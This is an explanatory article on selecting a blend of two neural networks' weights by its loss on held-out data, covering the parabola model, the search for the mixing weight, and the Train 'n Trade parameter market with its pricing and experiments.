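# Try-before-purchase mixing of model weights: choosing a blend of two models by its loss on held-out data

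## Blending two trained models and the loss on the line between them

Try-before-purchase mixing combines two trained neural networks into one. A developer averages the networks' weights in some proportion, measures how well the result performs on held-out data, tries other proportions and keeps the best. The name comes from *Train 'n Trade* (2023) by Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, which proposes a market where organisations buy and sell trained weights and a broker tests a mixture for the buyer before the sale. Engineers also use the method outside such markets to fit a shared model to many separate users, to reduce the side effects of adapting a general model to one task, and to merge snapshots of a single language model. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Song and Zheng trace the wider practice to two findings from 2018, that low-loss curves connect separately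 trained networks and that averaging snapshots from a single training run gives a network that performs better on new data.

### Parameters, loss and held-out data

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, and applies layers of multiplications and simple non-linear operations to produce a probability for each possible label or next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers also call them weights, but they are different from the mixing weight, which is the share of one model in a blend. The symbol θ denotes the full list of a network's parameters.

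A loss function puts a number on the network's error. For one example s, the loss ℓ(θ, s) grows as the output gets worse. The loss on a dataset of n examples is the average:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ, sᵢ)

For classifiers and language models, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is measured in nats. A model with an average loss of 0.50 nats typically gives the correct answer a probability of about e^(−0.50) ≈ 0.61.

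Training lowers this average by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance the other way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Pre-training typically starts from random parameters and uses a large and varied dataset. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning as ordinary training that starts from the pre-trained parameters.

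A network scores better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, so developers hold some data back. Choosing a blend requires two separate held-out sets. The developer chooses the proportions using scores on the reference set, then measures the finished model on the test set. One set cannot do both jobs, because a developer who tries fifty candidates and keeps the top scorer has partly picked the one that was lucky on those examples. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026), a study of merging models for different tasks, uses two disjoint groups of 200 held-out examples per task, one for selecting the models to merge and one for choosing among at most 50 candidate merges for each pair of tasks. It reports gains only on the official test split, which played no part in those choices.

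### Averaging parameters and averaging predictions

Take two networks A and B with the same architecture, so that every entry of θ_A has a counterpart in θ_B. The blend with mixing weight ν is

θ(ν) = (1 − ν)·θ_A + ν·θ_B, with 0 ≤ ν ≤ 1.

If a parameter equals 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, the blend with ν = 0.25 sets it to 0.3. As ν runs from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line through parameter space from A to B, the two endpoints. The selection rule picks the point on that line with the lowest loss on the reference set:

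ν* = argmin over ν in [0, 1] of L_ref(θ(ν))

"Argmin" means the value of ν at which the loss is smallest. Papers also write the mixing weight as α, β or λ. Huang and colleagues leave ν = 0 out of the broker's search. This changes little in practice, because a buyer who sees no gain declines the trade and keeps A.

A blend is easy to confuse with an output ensemble. An ensemble keeps both networks, runs each of them on the input x and averages what they return:

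f_ens(x) = (1 − ν)·f(x; θ_A) + ν·f(x; θ_B)

Blending two models' weights would give the same outputs as ensembling the models if a network's output were linear in its parameters, but it is not. For example, a network with two parameters, u and v, might return u·v·x. If A has u = v = 1 and B has u = v = −1, both return x, and so does any ensemble of them. The halfway blend has u = v = 0 and returns zero for every input.

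The advantage of a blend is that it needs only one pass per input, while an ensemble of k models needs k. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 256 language tasks, using ten adapters, which are small sets of fine-tuned parameters added to the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Phi-2. The ensembles reached a lower loss than the blends but needed ten times as many passes. For both methods, proportions learned from data worked better than equal ones.

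The tiny network also has a loss barrier, a stretch of the line where the loss is higher than at the endpoints. If x is the correct output, A and B both have zero loss and the blend between them is useless. Song and Zheng measure a barrier's height as the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse endpoint. Networks that started from different random values often have a barrier between them. Engineers try to lower it by neuron matching, which reorders one network's hidden units to correspond to the other's. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually avoid the problem because they have moved only a short way from it and their hidden units keep their roles from pre-training.

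A shared starting point does little to prevent a loss barrier between two models when the weights of one have since moved far. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, computed the loss at eleven evenly spaced blends between a base language model and its instruction-tuned version, and found no barrier in four model families of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the loss rose by about 2.7 nats on the way from the tuned version to the base. It rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for two specialised models, one for coding and one for mathematics, whose makers had continued pre-training from the same Qwen2.5 base.

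In the four model families where Wang found no barrier, the loss on encyclopedia text fell steadily from the tuned model to the base model, whose loss was 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. No blend beat the base model on that text. Two models with no barrier between them can be blended, but the blend may not have a lower loss than the better of the two.

### The parabola model

A simple model of the loss tells when a gain exists. Any smooth function looks like a parabola over a short enough stretch, so suppose that the loss along the line is

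L(ν) = L_A + gν + ½cν²,

where L_A is the loss of model A, g is the slope of the loss on leaving A, and c is the curvature, the second derivative with respect to ν. At ν = 1 the formula must return L_B, the loss of model B. That requirement fixes the slope:

g = (L_B − L_A) − c/2

The slope at any point is g + cν. For positive c the bottom of the parabola lies where the slope is zero, at

ν* = −g/c = ½ − (L_B − L_A)/c.

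If two models are equally good, their best blend is half and half. If B is the worse model, the best blend shifts towards A, and it shifts further when the loss curves less along the line between them.

When the curvature c is positive, some blend beats both endpoints exactly when the endpoint losses differ by less than c/2. Moving from A toward B initially lowers the loss if g < 0, which means L_B − L_A < c/2. Moving from B toward A initially lowers it if the slope at B, g + c, is positive, which means L_A − L_B < c/2. When both conditions hold, the bottom of the parabola lies strictly between the models. When one fails, the bottom lies at or beyond an endpoint, and that endpoint is the best choice. When the curvature is zero or negative, no blend beats the better endpoint. Wortsman and colleagues note more generally that an error curve can be convex (bowl-shaped) and still have its lowest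 point at one end.

Suppose that A has a loss of 0.50 on the reference set, B has 0.60, and the half-and-half blend has 0.45. On a parabola, the midpoint lies c/8 below the average of the endpoints. Here the average is 0.55 and the midpoint is 0.10 below it, so c = 0.8. Then g = 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.3, and ν* = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The loss at that point is 0.50 − 0.3²/(2 × 0.8), or about 0.444, which is 0.056 lower than A's loss. A blend can beat both models here because their losses differ by only 0.10, less than the limit of c/2 = 0.40.

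Three evaluations therefore determine the whole curve. The loss at the midpoint, which the developer has already measured, is only 0.006 above the minimum. The parabola is flat near its bottom, so a blend at a small distance d from ν* raises the loss by just ½cd².

If B is much worse, with a loss of 0.90, and A and the curvature are unchanged, the difference in loss is 0.40, exactly c/2. The slope g is then zero, and every step towards B raises the loss.

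| Mixing weight ν | Loss if L_B = 0.60 | Loss if L_B = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.525 |
| 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.600 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| 1 (B alone) | 0.600 | 0.900 |

In the last column, A alone is best, and an equal average of the two models would raise the loss by 0.10. If B's loss were 1.00, the formula would give ν* = −0.125, which is outside the permitted range, so the rule would again give ν = 0.

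The curvature depends on both the shape of the loss and the distance between the models. *OmniEVIE* (2026), a paper on merging models for search across text and images, shows this with a second-order expansion of the loss around a starting model. The slope is the dot product of the gradient and the parameter difference δ, and the curvature is δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling δ therefore quadruples the curvature. The best coefficient is again the negative of the slope divided by the curvature, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

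The same expansion gives the extra loss from using one mixing weight for the whole network. If each block of layers has its own parabola, with curvature h_b and optimum ν_b, a shared weight ν adds ½·Σ_b h_b(ν − ν_b)² to the loss. The researchers found that the best share of the new model was small for the layer that produces the final vectors and larger for the language layers.

Moving the weights away from model A does not by itself improve the model, because the slope of the loss depends on the direction. *BUMP* (2026) showed this with decoys for a small image classifier. Each parameter in a decoy was randomly given either its value in B or the mirror image of that value on the other side of A, so every parameter was exactly as far from A as it was in B. Blending A towards the decoys gave no significant gain in accuracy across 50 pairs of models.

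Curvature also decides the contest between a blend and an ensemble. Rearranged, the parabola reads

L(ν) = (1 − ν)L_A + νL_B − ½cν(1 − ν),

so a blend's loss lies below the weighted average of the endpoint losses by an amount proportional to c. An ensemble that averages logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities, can never end up above that weighted average, since cross-entropy is convex in the logits. A blend has no such guarantee. Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the gap between the two methods:

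L_blend − L_ens ≈ ½ν(1 − ν)·(V − c)

V measures how much the two models' logits disagree, and it shrinks when the blend's predictions are confident. The blend does better when the curvature exceeds this disagreement. In experiments on fine-tuned image classifiers, the approximation tracked the true gap closely once the highest learning rate was excluded, because that rate had moved the models far from their common starting point.

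The most direct test of the parabola's accuracy is in *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026), which used eight fine-tuned versions each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving 28 pairs per model family. For each pair, the researchers fitted a parabola to the scores of the two endpoints and the midpoint, then scored two other blends to check its predictions. The average error was 1.74 points for Gemma and 1.38 for Llama, on a 100-point average of five benchmarks. These are errors in benchmark scores, which don't necessarily track the loss.

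On the benchmarks used for selection, the best equal blend of two models beat the best single model by 6.8 points on Gemma and 2.6 on Llama. Given gains of this size, a three-point parabola is accurate enough to show whether blending is worthwhile, but too coarse to distinguish two neighbouring mixing weights.

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) gives indirect support for treating the loss on the line as a parabola when the models are near the end of training. It replaced the loss of 150-million-parameter language models with a second-order expansion at various points in training. The expansion reproduced the true loss curve late in training but departed from it early on. However, the experiment concerned further training steps and did not test blends.

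### Finding the mixing weight

The work in any search method can be counted in evaluations, each of which involves building a blend, running it over the reference set and recording the score. An evaluation takes less time than training. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove chosen knowledge from language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One tuning run took 10 to 37 minutes, a full evaluation took 2.7 to 4.4 minutes, and a check on a single metric took a few seconds.

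The simplest method is a grid search, which scores the blend at ν = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 and keeps the best. This takes eleven evaluations, including the two endpoints. A grid search assumes nothing about the shape of the curve and will reveal any barrier. If the curve is a parabola with curvature c and the grid points are h apart, the loss of the best grid point is at most ch²/8 above the minimum. With the curvature of 0.8 from the example, that bound is 0.001 for eleven points and 0.006 for five.

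*HR-Merge* (2026) includes a blending strength of zero among its candidates, which keeps the original model as an option and guarantees that the chosen model scores no worse than the original on the reference set. The guarantee doesn't extend to other data, because the strength that scores best on a finite sample may not be the best overall.

Fitting a parabola to three points avoids most of the grid evaluations. The losses L_A and L_B and the midpoint loss L_M give c = 4(L_A + L_B − 2L_M) and then the optimum ν*. A fourth evaluation at the predicted ν* checks the fit. Jeong and colleagues extend the scheme to T models, for which T(T + 1)/2 evaluations are enough, one for each model alone and one for each pair blended half and half. Eight models need 36 evaluations, which took 5.2 hours of processor time on Gemma and 3.9 on Llama, or roughly nine and seven minutes per evaluation.

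Much of the benefit came from measuring mixtures, before any formula was fitted. Jeong and colleagues compared the optimum of their fitted surface with the best of the 36 mixtures they had measured. On the selection benchmarks the difference was +1.08 points on Gemma and −1.04 on Llama, and both confidence intervals included zero. On separate benchmarks the fitted optimum scored 1.58 points lower on Gemma and 4.05 points higher on Llama. Small differences are to be expected on the data used for selection, because the parabola is flat near its minimum.

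Slopes can replace some of the scores. *Empirical study towards understanding line search approximations for training neural networks* (2019) explains that fitting a one-dimensional parabola takes three independent pieces of information, but fitting its slope takes only two, and the slope is enough to locate the minimum. In the example, the slopes are −0.3 at A and +0.5 at B, and a straight line between them crosses zero at 0.375. Each slope requires a backward pass through the network as well as a forward one.

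Gradient descent can also adjust ν as if it were a trainable parameter. The slope of the loss with respect to ν is the dot product of the gradient at the blend and θ_B − θ_A. With a step size of 1, the first two steps in the example move ν from 0.5 to 0.40 and then to 0.38. The method scales well to many mixing weights, such as one per layer, but it needs a differentiable loss and holds several models in memory at once. The memory requirement also kept learned soups, a variant for many models, from being used on large networks.

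Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between time and memory in *αTransfer*. They merged eight versions of ViT-L/14, an image model with about 300 million parameters, each fine-tuned for a different task. Grid search over one shared coefficient took 11.43 hours and used 2.12 gigabytes of memory. AdaMerging, a gradient method with a coefficient for each task, took 1.69 hours and used 17.84 gigabytes. Accuracy was almost equal, at 75.98% for grid search and 75.67% for AdaMerging. AdaMerging lowers the uncertainty of the model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs instead of using a labelled reference set, so the reference and test sets are no longer clearly separate.

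The remaining option is black-box search, which uses only scores. Evolutionary methods draw a batch of candidate mixing weights, keep the better ones and draw the next batch around them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the point that looks most promising. Both are worth using when there are many mixing weights, since a grid of eleven values for each of eight weights would need 214 million evaluations. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, an evolutionary search with 200 evaluations scored 67.4 on Gemma against 66.2 for their 36-evaluation fit, but took 26.8 hours of processor time instead of 5.2. On Llama, the search scored 64.6 against 56.6, but it could choose coefficients that add up to more than one. The best sets it found added up to between 2.5 and 2.8, so they were not blends.

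A complex search method is unnecessary when there is only one mixing weight to choose and the loss varies smoothly along the line between the models. Yang and colleagues use a bisection-style search, which repeatedly narrows the interval around the best blend found so far.

When evaluations take a lot of compute, reducing the compute for each one may save more. Crisostomi (2026) reports in *Model Merging* that item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates ability from a selection of questions, cut the evaluation compute of evolutionary search by up to a factor of 50. Huang, Tam and colleagues ran the whole grid search on a smaller model of the same family and used the resulting coefficient for the large model. The search took 1.88 hours, and the large model lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. With a different small model, it lost about three points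 and did no better than a simple average.

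## The parameter market: testing a blend before buying the weights

A buyer has to see information to know what it is worth, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues (2024) address this problem, which they call the buyer's inspection paradox, in *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. Trained weights have the same problem, since anyone who holds a copy can use them. In *Train 'n Trade*, the broker solves it by holding the weights until both sides agree on a price.

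The idea comes from markets for training data. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris (2020), in *Try Before You Buy*, surveyed more than 75 data marketplaces and found that almost all gave buyers only a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample. They proposed that the marketplace run the buyer's learning algorithm on each dataset and report the accuracy. For ten datasets this takes ten scores, compared with 1,023 to score every combination. In simulations, the ten scores were almost as useful as all 1,023 when each extra dataset added less than the one before. In another version, the marketplace measures how much a dataset adds to the data the buyer already owns, and can cap the number of trials to prevent abuse.

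Sellers also have a reason to object to a trial, because data that leak before payment lose their value. *Try before You Buy* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which sellers encrypt their data and the buyer encrypts its model. A cloud server then runs the encrypted model on the encrypted data. Only the buyer can decrypt the predictions, and it uses them to choose which data to buy.

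Huang and colleagues argue that a trial matters even more for weights than for datasets. Simple statistics give some information about a dataset, but the value of weights becomes clear only when a model runs with them. The broker also has to combine the weights with the buyer's model before there is anything to test.

### One round of trading

The market has two agents, A and B, whose models have the same architecture. A round of trading goes as follows.

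1. Each agent trains its model a little further on its own data.
2. Both agents send their weights to the broker, who holds a reference set with samples from both agents' data distributions.
3. For each buyer, the broker performs neuron matching on the seller's model and then searches for the best mixing weight.
4. The broker privately tells each agent how much it would gain.
5. An agent that would gain asks for a quote, and the broker passes the buyer's mixing weight to the seller.
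6. Both sides tell the broker what they think the weights are worth, and the broker sets a price. If the seller wants more than the buyer will pay, the trade fails.
7. The broker sends the blend to the buyer and the payment to the seller.

The broker runs one search for each agent as a buyer:

α = argmin over ν in (0, 1] of L_ref((1 − ν)·θ_A + ν·θ_B)

β = argmin over ν in (0, 1] of L_ref((1 − ν)·θ_B + ν·θ_A)

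Here α is the share of B's model in the blend for A, and β is the share of A's model in the blend for B. The gain-from-trade is the improvement that the buyer gets from the blend over its own model. For A it is

Δ_A = L_ref(θ_A) − L_ref(blend for A),

and Δ_B has the same form. Huang and colleagues also allow other measures, such as the ratio of the two losses. In a market with more than two agents, a buyer chooses the trade with the largest gain.

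A buyer that receives a blend can in effect recover the seller's whole model from it, even if the seller's weights make up only 37.5% of the blend. The buyer, A, knows its own weights and α, so it can compute B's weights as (blend − (1 − α)·θ_A)/α, in the order that the neuron matching gave them.

### Why the search leaves out zero

The interval (0, 1] excludes 0, so the broker always proposes a blend that includes some of the seller's model. When the buyer would do best to keep its own model, the interval may contain no best ν. In the earlier example where B has a loss of 0.90, a smaller ν is always better, and there is no smallest positive ν. A broker that tries values 0.1 apart would return ν = 0.1, where the loss is 0.504.

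The purchase decision repairs this. A sees a gain of −0.004 and declines, which is the same as choosing ν = 0. Huang and colleagues write the outcome with an indicator I, which is 1 if the agent buys and 0 if it does not:

θ_A ← (1 − I)·θ_A + I·(blend for A)

A separate decision about whether to trade would be necessary even if the search included zero, because the search measures only the loss. A trade that lowers the loss can still fail over the price.

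### One blend for both buyers

Both searches cover the same blends, because a blend with a share ν of A's model has a share 1 − ν of B's. If the loss has a single lowest point strictly between the two models, both searches find it, so β = 1 − α and the broker offers both agents the same blend. When A's model has a loss of 0.50 and B's has 0.60, α is 0.375 and β is 0.625.

Neuron matching does not change this as long as the reordering for one buyer is the exact reverse of the reordering for the other, because the two agents then receive the same network with its hidden units in a different order. An approximate matching method could give reorderings that are not exact reverses, and then the lines and blends may differ slightly.

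If both agents buy, they leave the round with the same model. Any gains in the next round come from the training they do separately between rounds. This is a serious drawback for competitors, because each sale removes the seller's lead in quality.

When the lowest loss is at an endpoint, only one agent benefits from buying. If B's loss is 1.00, A's own model has the lowest loss on the line. A declines, and B's search returns β = 1, so B replaces its model with A's.

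### Setting the price

Huang and colleagues treat the price as a Nash bargaining problem, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which the best deal is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' benefits. Let P_A be the price of A's weights and P_B the price of B's. Let v_B(A) be the most that B would pay for A's weights, and v_A(A) the least that A would accept for them. The benefits are

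U_A = (P_A − v_A(A)) + (v_A(B) − P_B)

U_B = (P_B − v_B(B)) + (v_B(A) − P_A)

The prices cancel in the sum U_A + U_B, so the total benefit is fixed and the product is largest when the two sides share it equally. Setting U_A = U_B gives the net amount that B pays A:

P_A − P_B = ½·[v_B(A) + v_A(A) − v_A(B) − v_B(B)]

Only this difference matters when both agents buy. A simple way to reach it is to price each set of weights halfway between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Huang and colleagues do this in their algorithm for a single trade.

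A buyer will pay at most its gain-from-trade. In the example where A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.60, the blend's loss is 0.444, so A gains 0.056 and B gains 0.156. The payment also depends on what the sellers ask for. If each seller values its weights as the buyer does, A's weights cost 0.156 and B's cost 0.056, so B pays A a net 0.10. If the sellers would accept any price, because copying weights costs them nothing, B pays A a net 0.05.

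| Sellers ask for | Price of A's weights | Price of B's weights | B pays A, net | A's gain after payment | B's gain after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.078 | 0.028 | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| The buyer's full gain | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.156 | 0.056 |

These amounts are in units of loss. Converting them to money requires assuming that a 0.01 improvement is worth the same to both agents, which is unlikely for companies of different sizes.

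When sellers ask for the full gain, the payment equals L_B − L_A, the difference in loss between the two original models. The blend's loss cancels because both agents receive the same blend.

Huang and colleagues give the payment in this case as Δ_A − Δ_B, which has the wrong sign. They define a buyer's valuation as the buyer's own gain, so v_B(A) = Δ_B and v_A(B) = Δ_A, and their price formula gives Δ_B − Δ_A. With the printed sign, A would have to pay B 0.10 even though A has the better model. The corrected sign matches their description of the pricing experiment, in which an agent's weights cost more while that agent has the better model.

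### What a seller can infer about the buyer's gain

A seller does not usually know how much the buyer would pay. Huang and colleagues apply a rule from the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions. Suppose that the seller has a probability distribution for the buyer's valuation, and F(P) is the probability that the valuation is at most P. If the seller asks for P, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − F(P), so the expected revenue is P·(1 − F(P)). It is highest at

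P* = (1 − F(P*)) / F′(P*).

If the seller thinks every valuation between 0 and u is equally likely, P* is u/2. With u = 0.30, A asks for 0.15. B would pay up to 0.156, so the trade succeeds, and the halfway price is 0.153. With u = 0.40, A asks for 0.20 and the trade fails, although both agents could have benefited.

Myerson's price is the best one for a seller who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the broker raises the price to the midpoint between the seller's price and the buyer's. A seller who expects this should ask for less, provided that the buyer reports its valuation honestly. The best price then satisfies P = (1 − F(P)) / (2F′(P)), which gives P = u/3 in the same example. With u = 0.30, the seller earns 0.100 on average by asking for 0.10, compared with 0.094 by asking for 0.15.

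The seller can do better than guess, because the broker has already told it something about the buyer. Theorem 4.1 in *Train 'n Trade* covers linear models, with the gain measured as a ratio: the squared distance from the agent's own parameters to the true ones, divided by the same distance for the blend. A ratio above 1 is an improvement. A seller who knows α, β and its own gain Δ_A can bound the buyer's gain:

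[(1 − s(1 − α)) / ((1 − β) + sk)]² ≤ Δ_B ≤ [(1 + s(1 − α)) / ((1 − β) − sk)]²

where s = √Δ_A and k = 1 − α − β + 2αβ. The proof writes B's parameters in terms of the blend and A's parameters, then uses the triangle inequality to limit how far B's parameters and B's blend can be from the true ones.

The bounds can be wide. For α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and Δ_A = 1.44, they put Δ_B between 0.41 and 8.9, so A cannot tell whether B would gain. Accounting for both agents receiving the same blend narrows the range to between 0.90 and 2.40. If the blend is also the closest point on the line to the true parameters, Δ_B is exactly 1.03.

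The upper bound also requires its denominator, (1 − β) − sk, to be positive, a condition the theorem leaves out. If two models are equally good and the halfway blend reduces the squared error by a factor of 9, both agents have a gain of 9, but the formula gives an upper bound of 6.25.

For neural networks, the parabola from the previous section gives a simpler answer. With the gain measured as a difference in loss, A's loss is ½cα² above the minimum and B's is ½c(1 − α)² above it. Therefore

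Δ_B = Δ_A · ((1 − α)/α)².

In the example, 0.056 × (0.625/0.375)² is 0.156, which is B's gain. The broker reports each gain privately, but wherever the parabola fits well, each agent can work out the other's gain from its own. A seller can then ask for nearly the buyer's whole gain and doesn't need Myerson's rule. In their pricing experiment, Huang and colleagues set the seller's price at a more cautious estimate, the lower bound from the theorem.

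### Trust in the broker

The broker holds both agents' complete weights before either has agreed to a sale. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest broker could use the models itself, misreport the gains, or trade on what it learns before the agents can. They suggest paying the broker a transaction fee, and point out that stockbrokers and escrow companies are trusted in similar roles.

A buyer can score the blend on its own data after delivery and would notice if the broker had greatly exaggerated the gain. But it can't tell whether the broker understated a gain, because it never receives that blend. A seller also can't tell whether the broker kept a copy of its weights.

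The reference set has samples from both agents' distributions, so a buyer whose users' data resembles only its own training data may gain less than the broker reports. In the experiments with neural networks, the broker had the full training data, while each agent had only a tenth of the examples for half of the classes. A real broker with so much data could train a good model without either agent. Huang and colleagues argue that testing does not need a large dataset, but their experiments do not show how well the market works with a small one.

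They also assume that the market protects privacy, although attackers can sometimes recover training data from weights. They suggest using watermarks and transaction hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the weights, to discourage buyers from reselling.

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. Song and colleagues assume that the cloud server follows its instructions but may try to learn from the data and model it handles, so their system encrypts both. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for blockchain data markets, where neither the model's owner nor the data's owner wants to reveal anything before a sale. Both systems score data, but a parameter market would also have to match neurons and build blends without revealing the weights.

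### Later markets for models and data

Later designs differ mainly in who can test what, and when. *An Auction-based Marketplace for Model Trading in Federated Learning* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction in which organisations that train models together without pooling their data bid for each other's models. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies buyers who order a finished model without knowing its quality. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market with posted prices for fine-tuned language models, and *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) examines when sellers of data would offer a free trial.

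| Market | What the buyer receives | Test before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A blend | Yes, by the broker |
| Cui and colleagues | An average of its own model and those it bought | No trial before bidding, but the payment depends on the measured gain |
| Li and colleagues | A finished model | Yes, by the buyer, who bears the cost |
| Shen and colleagues | A fine-tuned model to train further | Yes, by the platform |
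| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Data from one seller | Only if sellers offer free samples |

In the federated auction, a buyer bids a price per unit of improvement and pays nothing if its model does not improve. This protects the buyer without a trial. However, the buyer measures the improvement itself and reports it to the central server, so it could pay less by understating the gain. A buyer that wins several models pays each seller according to the total improvement, so a seller whose model added nothing still earns money if the others helped. The server also averages the models in proportion to how much data each organisation has, rather than searching for a mixing weight.

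On handwritten digits, with one of three bidding strategies, the auction system of Cui and colleagues produced a higher trading volume than a standard second-price auction (93.2 against 61.9), but the average accuracy of the buyers' models was lower (97.4% against 97.9%).

In Li and colleagues' market, the seller may send a cheaper model than the buyer ordered, and the buyer can test the delivered model on its own data before paying. Rejecting a bad model saves the buyer at most the price of the ordered model minus the value of the worst model to the buyer. If testing costs more than that, the buyer never tests and the seller always sends the worst model.

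Even a nearly free test may not stop a seller from cheating. Suppose that a poor model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while a good one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. A buyer who orders the good model and receives the poor one still gains 1, so it would accept the poor model whatever the test showed, and the seller can cheat safely. A buyer who foresees this orders the poor model and gains 2, instead of the 990 it would gain from an honest sale of the good one. Hiding the order from the seller does not solve the problem, because buyers then stop testing and sellers always deliver the worst model.

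An honest broker prevents this kind of substitution because it tests and delivers the same weights. The platform in *LLM eBay* has the narrower task of checking how sellers describe their models' writing style. Buyers look for a style close to their own so that they need less further training. The platform runs each model on hidden prompts, measures the style of the output and publishes the average of the claimed and measured styles. It then adjusts the seller's payment according to how closely the claimed and measured styles match. With the default settings, a perfect match earns a bonus of 60% of the price, and a mismatch costs the seller at most 12%.

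Even so, Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for these sellers only if the extra profit from sales that a false claim attracts does not exceed the resulting loss in payments. In a test with real fine-tuned models, buyers using the platform needed 8.5% fewer training steps than buyers who relied on the sellers' claims (95% confidence interval, 1.0% to 15.9%).

Sellers may also refuse to offer a trial. In the model that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse, each seller decides how many free samples to give before it knows how good its data will be for the next buyer. If the data are poor, the samples reveal this and the seller probably loses the sale. If the data are good, the seller is more likely to win the sale but may earn less, because a buyer needs fewer samples when each one is more accurate. When the gap between good and poor data is large enough, there is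 an equilibrium in which no seller gives free samples.

Competition can reverse this. With enough sellers, each gives the maximum number of free samples, because a seller who gives fewer will almost certainly lose to a rival whose data look better. In simulations with two to ten sellers and a limit of five samples, the only equilibrium with ten sellers was for all of them to give five, however large the gap in quality. With few sellers and a large gap, there was an equilibrium in which they gave none.

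Only part of this argument carries over to weights. A buyer of weights takes a whole model and cannot respond to high quality by buying less, so owners of good models have less to lose from a trial. Owners who are unsure how their model will perform for a particular buyer still risk a poor score. In a parameter market with only two agents, no rival seller pressures them to take that risk.

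## What the parameter market's experiments and proofs show

Huang and colleagues tested their market on small image classifiers and linear regression, and proved theorems about how quickly a buyer's training converges. The image experiments involved no payments, so their results measure only whether the blends were useful.

### The image experiments

Two agents trained classifiers on different parts of the same dataset. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), which each have ten classes, agent A had every training example for five classes and a tenth of the examples for the other five. Agent B had the reverse. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, each agent was short of data for 100. About 9% of each agent's examples came from the classes it was short of, but together the two agents held the whole dataset.

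The MNIST network had five hidden layers of 32 units and roughly 30,000 parameters. For the other two datasets, the agents trained ResNet20, an image network with about 270,000 parameters. The agents started from different random parameters and trained for 60 epochs, each a single pass through an agent's own data. After the first five epochs, they traded at the end of every epoch.

In the experiment's four conditions, agents trained alone, averaged the two models equally each round (ν = 0.5, with no broker or neuron matching), used a broker that tuned ν, or used a broker that tuned ν and matched neurons. The equal average is FedAvg, the standard federated learning method, which weights each model by its owner's amount of data.

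| Test accuracy (%) | Agent | Alone | Equal average | Tuned ν | Tuned ν with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 68.50 | 81.98 | 84.64 | 86.96 |
| MNIST | B | 72.97 | 81.98 | 84.64 | 86.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | A | 71.14 | 70.35 | 78.31 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 70.56 | 67.85 | 78.31 | 79.90 |
| TinyImageNet | A | 21.67 | 19.95 | 31.28 | 31.69 |
| TinyImageNet | B | 15.89 | 19.33 | 31.30 | 31.82 |

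Every agent did better with the full market than alone, by between 8.8 and 18.5 points. Subtracting neighbouring columns separates the contributions.

| Change in accuracy (points) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average instead of training alone | A +13.5, B +9.0 | A −0.8, B −2.7 | A −1.7, B +3.4 |
| Tuned ν instead of an equal average | +2.7 for both | A +8.0, B +10.5 | A +11.3, B +12.0 |
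| Matching added to tuned ν | +2.3 for both | +1.6 for both | A +0.4, B +0.5 |

Tuning ν gained 8 to 12 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, while matching made only a small difference on every dataset. Huang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, but they trained the non-trading agents more than once, which allows a rough estimate. On CIFAR-10, agent B reached 70.56% in this experiment and 74.99% in a later one with the same allocation of data. This 4.4-point difference is larger than any gain from matching, and larger than the gain from tuning on MNIST. The gains from tuning on the other two datasets are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

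Those gains may not come from ν alone. With a broker, an agent can also decline a trade, so one agent's bad epoch does less damage than it does under equal averaging. Equal averaging should also leave both agents with the same network, but while their scores are identical on MNIST, they differ by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. One possible cause is batch normalisation, which keeps running statistics of the data the network has seen. ResNet20 uses it and the MNIST network does not. If each agent kept its own statistics, the equal average had a handicap unrelated to the mixing weight.

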